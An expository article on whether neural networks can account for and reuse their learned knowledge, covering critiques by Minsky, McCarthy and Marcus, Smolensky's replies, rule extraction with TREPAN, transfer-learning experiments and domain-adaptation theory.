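# Whether neural networks can account for what they have learned, and whether that knowledge can be reused

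## What it means for a network to hold, explain and reuse knowledge

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are right, without a programmer writing the rules. The weights then hold whatever the network has learned about faces, grammar or chess.

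Critics have complained since at least the 1980s that neural networks need hand-labelled examples, cannot state what they have learned, and cannot reuse what they learn for one task on the next. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, called the second of these failings the "Problem of Opacity" in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). John McCarthy, another founder of the field, expected in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) that a network built for one question might have "no salvage value" for a richer one. To judge these complaints, we need to know where a network keeps its knowledge and what would count as explaining or reusing it.

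### Units, weights and activations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* divides a network's units into three classes: input units receive the data, output units deliver the result, and hidden units do the processing in between. The hidden units are usually arranged in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. A unit's activation is the number it computes for a particular input, and a weight is a positive or negative number that gives the strength of one connection. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that gives zero until the sum passes a threshold. The network recomputes its activations for each input, but its lasting knowledge is in the weights and thresholds, which are set by training.

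Suppose a unit has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Its weights are both 0.7 and its threshold is 1, so it fires when 0.7a + 0.7b is above 1. Another unit has weights of 0.9 and 0.6 and a threshold of 1.2.

| a | b | 0.7a + 0.7b − 1 | 0.9a + 0.6b − 1.2 | Which units fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | neither |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | neither |
| 0 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | neither |
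| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | both |

Both units compute "a and b", yet they have no number in common. Someone who saw only the weights and thresholds would have to work through the possible inputs to find that the units agree. They also couldn't tell from the numbers what a and b stand for. The same unit could sound a fire alarm if a is a smoke detector and b a heat detector, or approve loans if it were wired to other inputs. Units with nearly the same numbers can also hold different knowledge. Lowering the first unit's threshold from 1 to 0.5 makes it fire whenever either input is on, so it computes "a or b" instead.

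A network with two binary inputs has four possible input combinations, but one with thirty has more than a billion, so nobody can list all the responses of a network of useful size to find out what it has learned.

A representation is a pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input. Most representations are spread across many units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it naive to expect each hidden unit in a larger network to stand for one thing, and gives NETtalk, a 1987 network that turned English text into speech sounds, as an example. NETtalk had no single unit for vowels; they produced one characteristic pattern of activity across all its hidden units, and consonants produced another.

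### How training puts knowledge into the weights

Training by labelled examples requires a set of inputs, each paired with a label, which is the output the trainers want. For NETtalk, the inputs were stretches of English text and the labels were their phonetic transcriptions. The weights start at random values. The training program feeds in an input, compares the network's output with the label, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that would bring the two closer. It repeats this, typically for hundreds of thousands of rounds. If training goes well, the network also gives the right output for inputs outside the set.

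The two-input unit gives a simple example of how learned weights depend on their starting values as well as on the training. It starts with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 1, and is given the input a = 1, b = 1 with the label "fire". The weighted sum is 0.5, so the unit doesn't fire. Each time it misses in this way, both weights are raised by 0.1 and the threshold is lowered by 0.1. After one correction the sum is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.9. After two the sum is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the unit fires. It now computes "a and b" with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. If the weights had started at 0.1 and 0.5, the same two corrections would have left them at 0.3 and 0.7, which also compute "a and b".

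A network trained to predict the next word needs no human labeller, because the text already contains the correct output. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. In 1991, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained an early network this way on sentences with a vocabulary of 23 words. His grammar allowed constructions such as "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats … runs." To favour "runs" over "run", a network has to retain the fact that "man" is singular while processing two plural nouns. The text doesn't label "man" as singular, so the network has to learn this from which words come next.

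Developers of language models use this kind of prediction for pretraining, a first, broad round of training that produces a network they then use for many tasks. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained network's weights again by training it further on narrower data, such as a few thousand contracts in which lawyers have marked the risky clauses.

In-context learning uses facts or examples from the prompt (the text a user gives the network), which change the network's activations but not its weights. McCarthy gave a similar example in people. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for a "ch" sound in the standard romanised spelling of Chinese can apply the rule at once to the Chinese names in an English text. He argued that this can hardly come from an instant adjustment of thousands of connections in the brain, and he wanted to know how a system like NETtalk could be made to do the same.

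### The residual stream

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, a design that cuts text into words or pieces of words and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for this vector as it passes through the layers. It starts as an encoding of the word at that position. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in, so that at the end

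final vector = encoding of the word + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the last layer.

The network then converts the final vector into a score for every possible next word. Components called attention heads carry information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, so an early "man" can affect a verb several words later. The stream is a channel that does no processing itself. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and what one layer writes there persists unless a later layer removes it.

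What held for the two toy units also holds on a much larger scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. (For simplicity, their analysis omits a rescaling step that real transformers apply before each layer reads the stream.) For example, if a two-dimensional stream holds (3, 4), a layer that reads it along the direction (1, 0) gets 3. Rotating both by a quarter circle changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the reading direction to (0, 1), so the layer still gets 3. When two networks learn the same thing in separate training runs, therefore, nothing built into them favors storing it at the same coordinates.

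### Two senses of "account"

An account is a statement of what a network knows, in a form that someone outside the network can read and check.

Such a statement may be a recovered account, which an outside tool, not the network itself, produces by inspecting the network's weights or activations. The label "a and b" is a recovered account of the toy units, and anyone can check it by running the four cases.

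A self-report, by contrast, is an account that the network gives in its own output. A cook gives a self-report when a guest asks how she knows the caramel is ready and she answers that she goes by the colour. The toy unit could never do this, because it can only fire or not fire. A language model can produce sentences about itself, which may or may not be true.

Researchers studying the human mind made nearly the same distinction. In *Précis of Beyond modularity*, the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1994) proposed that children develop partly through "representational redescription", in which information already in the mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993) gives an example of an animal that lacks this process in *Learning and Labeling*, a commentary on a paper she wrote with Andy Clark. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the competing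 eggs out of the nest but "hasn't a clue" about the evolutionary reason, which a biologist can state in a sentence. The cuckoo has what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, writing about trained networks, called knowledge in the system that is not yet knowledge to the system.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith disagree with Dennett about where the second kind comes from. They think it more plausible that language is an effect of a deeper capacity for redescription. Dennett speculates that the capacity grows out of language, and that a child begins by mouthing labels ("Hot!" "Don't touch the stove!") with little idea of what they mean. If he is right, fluent labelling comes before understanding, and anything that has learned to produce sentences by imitation may also have little idea of what they mean.

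### Three senses of "portable"

Knowledge is portable if it can be used beyond what the network learned it for. The most familiar sense is portability to a new task. Dennett mentions a pianist who has trained only his hands but will probably play the pedals of an organ better than someone with no training.

Knowledge may also be portable to a new question about the same fact, though this is not necessarily easier than other kinds of reuse. Most people can recite the alphabet easily, but when asked which letter comes two before R, many run through part of it forwards to find the answer. They hold the order in a form that suits reciting better than working backwards.

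Reusing knowledge can also mean transferring it to another network or to a person. A cook can pass on a recipe by writing it down, but each apprentice has to acquire a feel for dough by handling it. Dennett thought that gradual training by association yields competences like the feel for dough, which are hard to transfer to other domains or individuals, although his own example of a pianist is a reason not to overstate this.

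Copying a file of weights to a second computer does not count as reuse, since the result is the same network twice. Moving knowledge into a different network is harder. The unit from the training example works with a threshold of 0.8. If that threshold is copied into the unit with weights of 0.9 and 0.6, that unit fires on a alone and no longer computes "a and b". The effect of each number depends on the others, so knowledge cannot move between networks piece by piece without some form of translation.

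### Why reuse and report can come apart

People can use knowledge widely without being able to report it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, in *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models*, observe that as someone's performance of a difficult task becomes more automatic, it becomes less open to conscious scrutiny. Fluent English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", and they use the same order with a noun they have just learned, though few could state the rule. A network might likewise apply what it has learned to many new tasks without ever outputting a correct statement of it, so success at reuse is not evidence of an ability to explain.

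A network can also give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its decision. A loan officer might reject an application because of the address and, in good faith, cite the applicant's income. Similarly, training on text enables a language model to give the standard explanation for a decision, whatever the decision was based on. If the model had rejected the application because of the address, citing income might be sound reasoning about loans, but it would be a false account of what the network did.

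Recovered accounts can go wrong in a similar way. If the first toy unit had a third input, c, with a weight of zero, an observer who recorded all the unit's inputs could read off c, even though c would have no effect on whether the unit fires. Finding a fact inside a network therefore does not show that the network uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or weights, to see whether the output changes.

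Researchers test these senses with different kinds of study. Transfer tests measure how well knowledge carries over to a new task and how many human labels this saves. Experiments with planted facts and known laws show whether a network can use the same knowledge to answer a new question. Readings of activations, backed by interventions, provide evidence about the accounts that researchers recover from a network, and tests of self-description provide evidence about its self-reports. Some researchers look for a single internal format that a network can use both to report its knowledge and to reuse it. Translation between networks tests whether knowledge can pass from one to another, and teaching experiments test whether it can pass to a person.

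## The arguments that a network's knowledge is sealed and single-purpose

Minsky wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which store knowledge as explicit rules and statements, and he thought both too inflexible on their own. Of the limits he listed for networks, he called opacity the most serious, meaning that the knowledge in a network's numbers "is not accessible outside that net". Other critics were more troubled by how little a network could do with its knowledge beyond the job it was trained for. Some of their arguments follow from how networks are built, and others were guesses about what networks would be able to do.

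### Knowledge without separable parts

A mechanic can explain why a car won't start by naming a part, such as the battery. Minsky argued that a network has no comparable part to point to when its knowledge is distributed, with each thing it has learned spread over many weights and each weight helping to store many things. A single weight then means nothing by itself, and the full set is far too large to serve as an explanation.

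Smolensky (1988), a leading defender of networks, granted much of this in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, which set out a connectionist theory of the mind, meaning one based on neural networks. He pointed out that, unlike a rule, a single connection can't support a conclusion by itself. Given the rule "if it rains, the match is off" and the fact that it is raining, we can conclude that the match is off without consulting another rule. Now suppose that unit i is active and adds 0.8 to the sum of unit j, which fires when its sum passes 0.5. If another active unit contributes −0.6, the sum is 0.2 and j stays off. We therefore can't tell from j's connection to i whether j will fire unless we also know what all its other connections contribute.

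This entanglement also affects learning. Smolensky's example is a 1986 network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to produce English past tenses. While its vocabulary is small and mostly irregular, the network reliably turns "go" into "went". Training on many regular verbs then creates a strong bias towards "-ed". The old connections are too weak to overcome it, so the network produces "goed". It produces "went" again only after much more training. Smolensky considered this a merit of the model, because children make the same mistake at about the same stage. It also means that a network can lose a fact by learning others.

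Alan Prince and Steven Pinker, two of Smolensky's commentators, replied that rules interact too. A rule that adds "-ed" to any verb also applies to "go", so a grammar needs some principle for deciding when a special case overrides the general rule. They were right that adding a rule can change what a whole grammar produces. But a reader can understand each rule before working out how it interacts with the rest, which no one can do with a weight.

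Minsky did not think opacity was peculiar to networks. Logicians often rewrite formulas in standard forms that are exact but hide their structure. Take this one:

(A and B) or (A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D) or (C and D)

It means that at least two of the four statements are true, which is much easier to understand in words. Writing out "at least ten of these twenty are true" in the same way would take 184,756 alternatives. A complete and correct account can therefore be useless to a reader. Minsky thought that hard problems call for concepts of intermediate size, and that a representation loses these concepts when its elements are too small or too large to mean anything.

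Minsky reasoned from this that a learner that can't pick out the parts of its own knowledge will have trouble working out which part deserves the credit for a success. It will also have trouble forming a new hypothesis by revising an old one, because it never formulated the old one. He predicted that uniform, distributed networks would work well up to a point and then stall on larger problems, unless something pushed them towards simpler and more localised internal structure. He hedged this heavily. He wrote that the size at which such networks failed might be "quite large enough for our purposes", and he believed that many small networks, suitably combined, could do almost anything.

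### One network, one job

Minsky also held that a trained network can do only what it has learned to do. Making it recognise a different class of patterns would generally require changing all its weights. An ordinary computer is easier to repurpose because its memory cells are interchangeable, so the same cell can hold a price today and a date tomorrow.

In *Perceptrons*, their book on the limits of early networks, Minsky and Seymour Papert had argued that a network trained to recognise an isolated pattern might miss it in a more complicated scene. Suppose a network detects a red square by checking for "red" and for "square". Shown a red circle next to a blue square, it finds both features and wrongly reports a red square. To avoid this, the network needs a way to assign each feature to the right object.

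McCarthy thought neural networks lacked elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to be extended to take additional phenomena into account. He said his challenge concerned what a system finally knows, not how it learns it. His test case was a network built in 1986 by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, which classified rooms from facts such as whether they contained a stove. He asked how it could learn to recognise a butler's pantry by its position between the kitchen and dining room, or to count a small windowless room as a closet if it adjoins only a bedroom.

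Training cannot make a network draw a distinction that its inputs leave out. For example, a house might have two small, windowless rooms with shelves, a pantry between the kitchen and the dining room and another room off a hallway. If the inputs describe only what is inside each room, they are identical, and the network must give both rooms the same label whatever its weights. A program that stores statements could add one about the pantry's location and keep everything else. The network would need new inputs, which is why McCarthy feared that nothing in the old network could be reused.

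The example reflects an older dispute. McCarthy recalled that computer vision researchers at Stanford and MIT in the 1960s had worked under the slogan "description, not mere discrimination". A robot that has to pick up a connecting rod needs to know where the rod is and which way it points, not just that there is one in the picture.

McCarthy's pronunciation example concerns a different limitation. His argument does not rule out NETtalk learning how to pronounce the Q in Chinese names through further training of its 20,000 weights, but his point was that a person can also learn the rule by being told it once.

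Three decades later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument about far larger networks in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He gave the example of a made-up word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister, but the deep networks he was describing could not learn from a definition in this way and needed large numbers of examples. Marcus also argued that what these networks learned transferred poorly. He cited experiments on the video game Breakout in which a trained network played badly after small changes, such as moving the paddle to a different height. He took such failures as evidence that the network had learned responses to familiar screens and had not learned general concepts of a paddle or a wall. He also considered the opacity of deep networks a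 liability, particularly in medicine and finance, where people may want to know how a system reached a decision.

Marcus listed together the complaints about labels, reuse and explanation that earlier critics had mostly made separately. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, but as one tool among several. Listing the complaints together doesn't show that they share a cause, and fixing one might not fix the others.

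### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed a common cause: knowledge can be in a system without being available to the rest of it. For example, many people can enter a PIN without hesitation but have to picture the keypad and watch where their finger goes when someone asks for the third digit. Watching the finger makes the PIN available to the rest of their thinking, so they can then say it aloud, notice that it contains a birth year, or add up its digits.

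In *The Cognizer's Innards*, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) argued that what a network learns stays implicit in the way it does its task. They wrote that a network's learning ends there, while a child goes on to a further process, which Karmiloff-Smith calls representational redescription. According to Brook's summary in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, this process repeats, producing a hierarchy of representations, each more explicit and accessible than the one before.

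If this is right, networks fail to explain and reuse their knowledge for the same reason, and a network that could redescribe its knowledge should get better at both stating it and applying it elsewhere. But the theory described what redescription achieves in children much more fully than it described a mechanism that engineers could build into a network.

Minsky suspected that the brain had evolved a way around the problem of opacity without ever solving it. He thought that some parts of the brain learn to model what other parts do. They may have some direct channels into those parts, but mostly they observe them from outside and generalise, "as though they were like miniature scientists". A rough model in familiar concepts is more useful than a perfect copy, which would be just as opaque as the original. Verbalisers, the recent language models trained to turn activations into sentences,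 also model a network from outside, but with an unusually direct channel into it.

If a mind describes itself through internal observers, as Minsky proposed, then even a sincere self-report is a theory about the mind and can be wrong. He accepted this for people, and wrote that the insights we seem to gain from self-examination are rarely genuine.

### Smolensky's reply

Smolensky conceded that McCarthy's complaint seemed to be "on target". He wrote that researchers found it hard enough to build a representation that was barely adequate for one task, so they rarely considered doing more. If the task grew even a little, they had to scrap the model. He attributed this to the field's immaturity.

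To represent relations between rooms, he suggested units that stand for combinations, such as a particular room in a particular role. One unit might be active only when the kitchen is on one side of the room in question. Researchers would then train the network on whole arrangements of rooms, so that it could distinguish the pantry from the identical room off the hallway. This would require new inputs and new training, so the suggestion shows that networks can represent relations, but not that the old room classifier could be saved.

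He answered the pronunciation example more fully by describing two ways a network might hold knowledge. Practised skill lies in connections that work in parallel and need long experience to tune. A memorised verbal rule is also stored in connections, but these recreate the rule as a pattern of activity, which the network then follows step by step. A reader who meets the name "Qin" tries the practised skill first, but the unusual spelling keeps it from settling quickly on a sound, which gives the slower rule time to act. With practice, the new pronunciation gradually becomes part of the skill.

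Smolensky derived several predictions about people from this account:

- Readers should at first be aware of using the rule.
- Other conscious activity should interfere with it.
- Names that need the rule should take a recognisably different amount of time.
- Readers should make many more mistakes if the rule concerns letters that English already pronounces in many contexts, for instance if T stands for "d" and K for "g", because the practised route would then produce an answer before the rule could act.

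Smolensky's reply depended on a network that could process language, and no one had built one that was good enough. He admitted that he did not know whether his idea for storing a rule after hearing it once would work. He also acknowledged that existing networks, lacking such rules, could not use instructions to find their way into a new domain, so a teacher had to generate their experience for them. But his reply narrowed McCarthy's complaint considerably. If he was right, NETtalk's problem was that it had no language in which anyone could tell it things, and a network with one might behave quite differently.

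Smolensky's position on opacity was between those of the critics and the enthusiasts. He expected that skilled, intuitive processing could usually be described exactly only in terms of individual units and connections. A description in everyday concepts would be incomplete, informal, or only approximately true. He compared the two levels to quantum mechanics and Newtonian mechanics. Newton's laws are strictly false, but engineers rely on them because physicists know roughly where they hold. An account of a network in everyday concepts could be valuable in the same way if someone worked out where it stops being accurate.

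Smolensky also argued that distributed knowledge has parts of a kind. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, had suggested taking a network's representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky worked through this with an imagined set of units. The remainder includes "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". It represents coffee as it appears in a cup, since coffee in a can would not touch porcelain. The parts of a distributed representation are therefore approximate and change with context, but they may still be regular enough for an outside tool to find. Smolensky's example locates them in patterns of activation, whereas Minsky had looked for meaning in the weights.

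### Extracting rules from a trained network

Other researchers tried to make networks readable without determining what their units meant. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a program that approximates a trained network with a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

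Suppose a network decides on loans from three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady job, has savings, and has defaulted in the past. It adds 0.6 for a job and 0.5 for savings, subtracts 0.7 for a default, and approves the loan if the total is above 0.3. To extract a tree by querying the network, a program can proceed as follows:

1. It feeds applications to the network, including invented ones, and records each decision. These decisions serve as labels, so no human has to supply any.
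2. It looks for the question that best separates approvals from rejections, and divides the applications by their answers.
3. It repeats this within each branch. If a branch has too few applications to go on, the program invents more and asks the network about them.
4. It stops dividing a branch when the decisions there agree, or when the tree reaches a chosen size.
5. It compares the tree with the network on fresh applications. The proportion on which they agree is the tree's fidelity.

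A tree for this network might first test whether the applicant has a default. Applicants without a default need a job or savings, and those with a default need both. If each question tests one input, the tree needs five questions. TREPAN can also test whether at least a certain number of conditions hold, so it needs only one question here: are at least two of "job", "savings" and "no default" true? The answer matches the network's output in all eight possible cases. This is the same kind of simplification as in Minsky's logical formula.

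Craven and Shavlik reported that the trees TREPAN extracted closely matched the networks, were accurate and comprehensible, and that the method scaled to large networks with many inputs. In his doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) explained that the method treats extraction as a learning problem in which the trained network is the thing to be learned. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* applied TREPAN to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and extracted a tree that predicted as accurately as the network.

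A tree can match a network's accuracy and still describe it poorly. If a network and a tree each forecast correctly on 60% of days whether the rate will rise or fall, they could disagree on as many as 80% of days, because their errors could fall on different days. Only fidelity measures how well the tree describes this particular network. Even a tree with perfect fidelity shows only what the network does, not how it does it, since two networks with quite different weights can make identical decisions. In this respect TREPAN resembles Minsky's miniature scientist, which learns about its subject by watching it. The method also needs inputs that people understand. A reader would learn very little about how a network recognises faces from a tree that tests the brightness of single pixels.

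### Early attempts at reuse

Brook wrote that connectionist models of the mind had largely not tackled the question of how knowledge becomes flexible and transferable to other tasks. Engineers had begun working on it by the early 1990s. Lorien Pratt gave a network starting weights adapted from those of a network trained on a related task. Her 1993 method estimated how useful each hidden unit's way of dividing the inputs was for the new task, then scaled the weights so that training could more easily overwrite the less useful ones. Networks that started this way learned significantly faster than networks with random starting weights.

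Rich Caruana trained one network on several related tasks at once, an approach he called multitask learning. The tasks shared a hidden layer, so what it learned for one was available to the others. In a medical application, the main task was to predict a pneumonia patient's risk from information available on admission. Caruana also had the network predict the results of laboratory tests that would be done later. Doctors would not have those results when they needed the prediction, but training on them improved the hidden layer, which improved the prediction of risk.

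These experiments count against the strongest reading of Minsky's claim, in which nothing learned for one job is useful for another. They are much weaker evidence against McCarthy, because neither method let anyone simply tell a network something new. Pratt's networks still needed training on the new task, and Caruana had to choose the extra tasks in advance.

### What follows from structure, and what was a bet

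Some of the critics' claims hold for whole classes of networks. A network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier inputs can't distinguish two situations that produce the same input. If a network's knowledge is distributed across many weights, nobody can read a fact from a single weight. Training such a network on a new fact also changes weights that other facts depend on, although the amount of damage varies with the network and the training.

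The claim that a network can do only what it has learned to do is harder to classify. By definition, a network with fixed weights computes one fixed function of its input. But the input can include an instruction. A network that takes two numbers and the word "add" or "multiply" can perform both operations while computing a single function. How many tasks one network can do therefore depends on what its inputs can specify and how far its training generalises. In-context learning specifies the task in the input, and so offers an answer to McCarthy that requires no change to the weights.

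The remaining arguments were guesses about results that were not yet known. The table lists them as predictions, worded more sharply than the critics worded them, with the kind of result that would count against each.

| Prediction | Whose argument it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each new task needs nearly as many labelled examples as it would without earlier training. | Marcus | Earlier training greatly reduces the labels needed for the same accuracy. |
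| Knowledge learned for one task is of little use on tasks that differ much from it. | Minsky; Marcus | A trained network learns clearly different tasks better than an untrained one. |
| A network cannot apply a new rule after being told it once. | McCarthy | It applies the rule correctly to new cases with no further training. |
| Knowledge acquired for one kind of question is unavailable for another. | Clark and Karmiloff-Smith | The network answers new kinds of question about the same fact. |
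| No outside tool can give an account of a large network that is both faithful and readable. | Minsky | A readable account correctly predicts the network's output on new inputs and after interventions. |
| A network's self-reports are missing, or are rough theories that are often wrong. | Clark and Karmiloff-Smith; Minsky | Self-reports agree with independent checks and are better than an outside observer's guesses. |
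| Another network or a person can learn what a network knows mainly by observing its behaviour. | Minsky | Access to its internal states conveys knowledge that its outputs alone do not. |
| Learning stalls as uniform networks take on larger problems. | Minsky | Such networks keep improving with size without developing more localised internal structure. |

The prediction about stalling is the hardest to test. Minsky named no size at which it should happen, so success at any given size does not refute him. He also allowed that a network might avoid stalling if its knowledge "crystallized" into distinct parts. If a very large network keeps improving, one would have to look inside it to find out whether its knowledge has separated in this way or Minsky's prediction was wrong.

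## Transfer tests, and how many human labels they save

Researchers use transfer tests to find out whether what a network learned on one task helps it with another. They train a network on the first task, replace its output layer with a new one that has random weights, and train it on the second task. They either freeze the old layers and train only the new one, or fine-tune the whole network. For comparison, they train a network with the same architecture on the second task from random weights. If the pretrained network does better on examples that neither network saw in training, the earlier training helped.

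The comparison can also measure how many labels earlier training saves. Suppose a network that starts from random weights needs 20,000 labelled X-rays to reach 90% accuracy, and one with earlier training needs 500. The earlier training has saved 19,500 labels, or 650 hours of work for a radiologist who spends two minutes on each. Any labels used in the earlier training reduce this saving, though they can be divided among the many later tasks that may reuse it.

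### Why a frozen network can manage with few labels

Suppose a frozen network turns each photograph into 1,024 numbers, and a birdwatcher wants to sort photographs into ten species. For each species, the new output layer has 1,024 weights and a bias, a number added to the weighted sum. That makes 1,025 fitted values per species and 10,250 in all. Fine-tuning such a network could mean adjusting 300 million values.

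Having fewer values to train helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a few labels will be enough. Many settings of the 10,250 values would fit a hundred labelled photographs perfectly, and some would do badly on new ones. The number of labels needed also depends on where the frozen network places the photographs. If it outputs only two numbers, and puts wrens near (4, 1) and owls near (1, 4), one labelled photograph of each is enough, because the birdwatcher can assign every new photograph to the nearer of the two labelled points. If wrens and owls are scattered over the same region, even a million labels won't make a simple output layer accurate.

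Freezing also prevents the kind of damage that made the past-tense network produce "goed". A frozen network doesn't change, so it can't lose an old skill while the new layer learns. A hundred ten-class tasks could share one frozen network and add only about a million fitted values in total. But the frozen network can't learn a distinction that its earlier training missed.

### Splitting ImageNet in two

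*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured how well each layer of a network can be reused for another task. The researchers took ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and randomly divided the classes into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. The networks classified 62.5% of new photographs correctly.

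They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, put untrained layers on top, and trained those on B. They repeated this for every number of copied layers from one to seven. If the result matched 62.5%, the copied layers were as useful for B as layers trained on B.

Accuracy could also drop because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and copying only some of them separates them. To test this, the researchers copied the first layers of the B network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. The task stayed the same, so any loss must come from the separation.

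Layers one and two transferred from A to B almost perfectly, layer three slightly worse, and layers four to seven clearly worse. The B-to-B networks also lost accuracy when the cut fell in the middle, especially after layers four and five, but lost little when it came at layer six or later. Most of the loss in the middle therefore came from separating layers that depended on each other, while most of the loss near the top came from features too specialised for A. The results for the middle layers support Minsky's point about parts, because they show that half a network may not work with a new other half, even on the task it was trained for.

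Yosinski and colleagues also made the halves as different as they could, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Even so, layers copied from the other half did better than frozen layers with random weights, and the random weights brought accuracy close to chance once three or more layers were frozen.

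When the researchers fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them, the networks beat the 62.5% baseline by an average of 1.6 points. Training on B alone for the same total time did not produce this gain. Learning 500 classes first therefore helped the networks classify 500 others, even though B had 645,000 labels of its own.

This experiment used labels for both tasks, so it saved none, but a side experiment suggests how many labels such networks needed. Trained from scratch on all 1,000 classes, the network reached 55% accuracy with up to 1,300 photographs per class, 48% with 500 and 38% with 250. With 100 per class, or 100,000 labels in total, it did no better than guessing. The researchers had chosen the training schedule using runs on the full collection, so other settings might have done better with 100,000 labels.

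### What theory can promise

It would be useful to know before collecting any new labels whether a classifier will work somewhere else. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered cases such as a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now has to serve a new one. The group's mail is the source domain, where labels are plentiful, and the new user's mail is the target domain. They proved that, for any filter chosen from a given class of possible filters,

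target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error.

The source error is the share of the group's mail that the filter gets wrong. The divergence depends on how often two filters from the class disagree with each other on source mail and on target mail. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 5% of source mail and 15% of target mail, half the divergence is 0.10. Measuring this requires no labels, because it doesn't matter which filter is right.

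The joint error is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single filter in the class can achieve. If the filter with the smallest total misclassifies 1% of source mail and 3% of target mail, the joint error is 0.04. A filter with a source error of 0.05 then has a target error of at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19.

The proof compares our filter with that best compromise:

1. When our filter is wrong about a target message, either the compromise is wrong too or the two disagree. So our target error is at most the compromise's target error plus their rate of disagreement on target mail.
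2. That rate is at most half the divergence above their rate of disagreement on source mail, by the definition of the divergence.
3. When the two disagree about a source message, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on source mail is at most the sum of their source errors.

Put together, these steps give our source error, half the divergence, and the compromise's two errors, which add up to the joint error.

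The bound's weakness is that nobody can measure the joint error without target labels. Suppose a fifth of everyone's mail advertises pills. The group marks these messages as spam, but the new user is a pharmacist who wants to read them. Everyone gets the same kinds of mail, so the divergence is zero, and no amount of unlabelled mail would reveal the disagreement. A filter that makes no mistakes on the group's mail will therefore be wrong about a fifth of the pharmacist's. The bound still holds, because any single filter must get the pill adverts wrong for one side or the other, so the joint error is at least 0.20.

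The bound can also be too loose to help. Estimating the divergence from a limited sample adds a safety margin of

4 × √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. For a two-class output layer on 1,024 frozen numbers, d is 1,025. With a million unlabelled images from each domain, a 5% risk and natural logarithms, the margin alone is about 0.69. Getting it down to 0.05 would take roughly 260 million images from each. A large bound doesn't mean that the classifier will fail, only that this theorem can't rule failure out.

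A few target labels help. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that minimises a weighted mix of source and target error. With equal weights, the mixed error differs from the target error by at most half of what the divergence and joint error contribute, which is 0.07 in the example above. The theorem still covers only reuse in which the question stays the same and the examples change, so it does not apply to McCarthy's room classifier, which needed a new category.

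### Learning from data that nobody has labelled

The saving is much larger if the earlier training needs no labels. Self-supervised learning makes this easy for text, where a 500-word page supplies about 500 training examples. Howard and Ruder, in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), pretrained a network on Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned it to sort film reviews and news stories. With 100 labelled examples, it matched networks trained from scratch on 10 to 20 times as many. When it also trained on unlabelled texts from the same task, it matched networks trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many labelled examples.

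Images are harder because they have no ready-made units like words, so researchers have to invent something to predict. One successful method, called self-distillation, uses two copies of a network, known as the student and the teacher:

1. A program cuts several overlapping or separate crops from one photograph.
2. Each copy turns a crop into probabilities over a long list of categories. Nobody has named the categories, and they acquire whatever meaning training gives them.
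3. The program adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop move towards the teacher's for another. If the teacher gives (0.9, 0.1) and the student (0.6, 0.4), the usual measure of mismatch is 0.55. It falls to 0.36 if the student moves to (0.8, 0.2).
4. The program moves the teacher's weights a small step towards the student's, and starts again with another photograph.

A crop of a dog's head and a crop of its back share few pixels, so the student can match them reliably only by responding to something like "dog". Giving the same output for every photograph would also produce a match, so the program rebalances the teacher's outputs to keep any one category from taking over. Many versions also hide patches of the image from the student and train it to predict the teacher's output for them.

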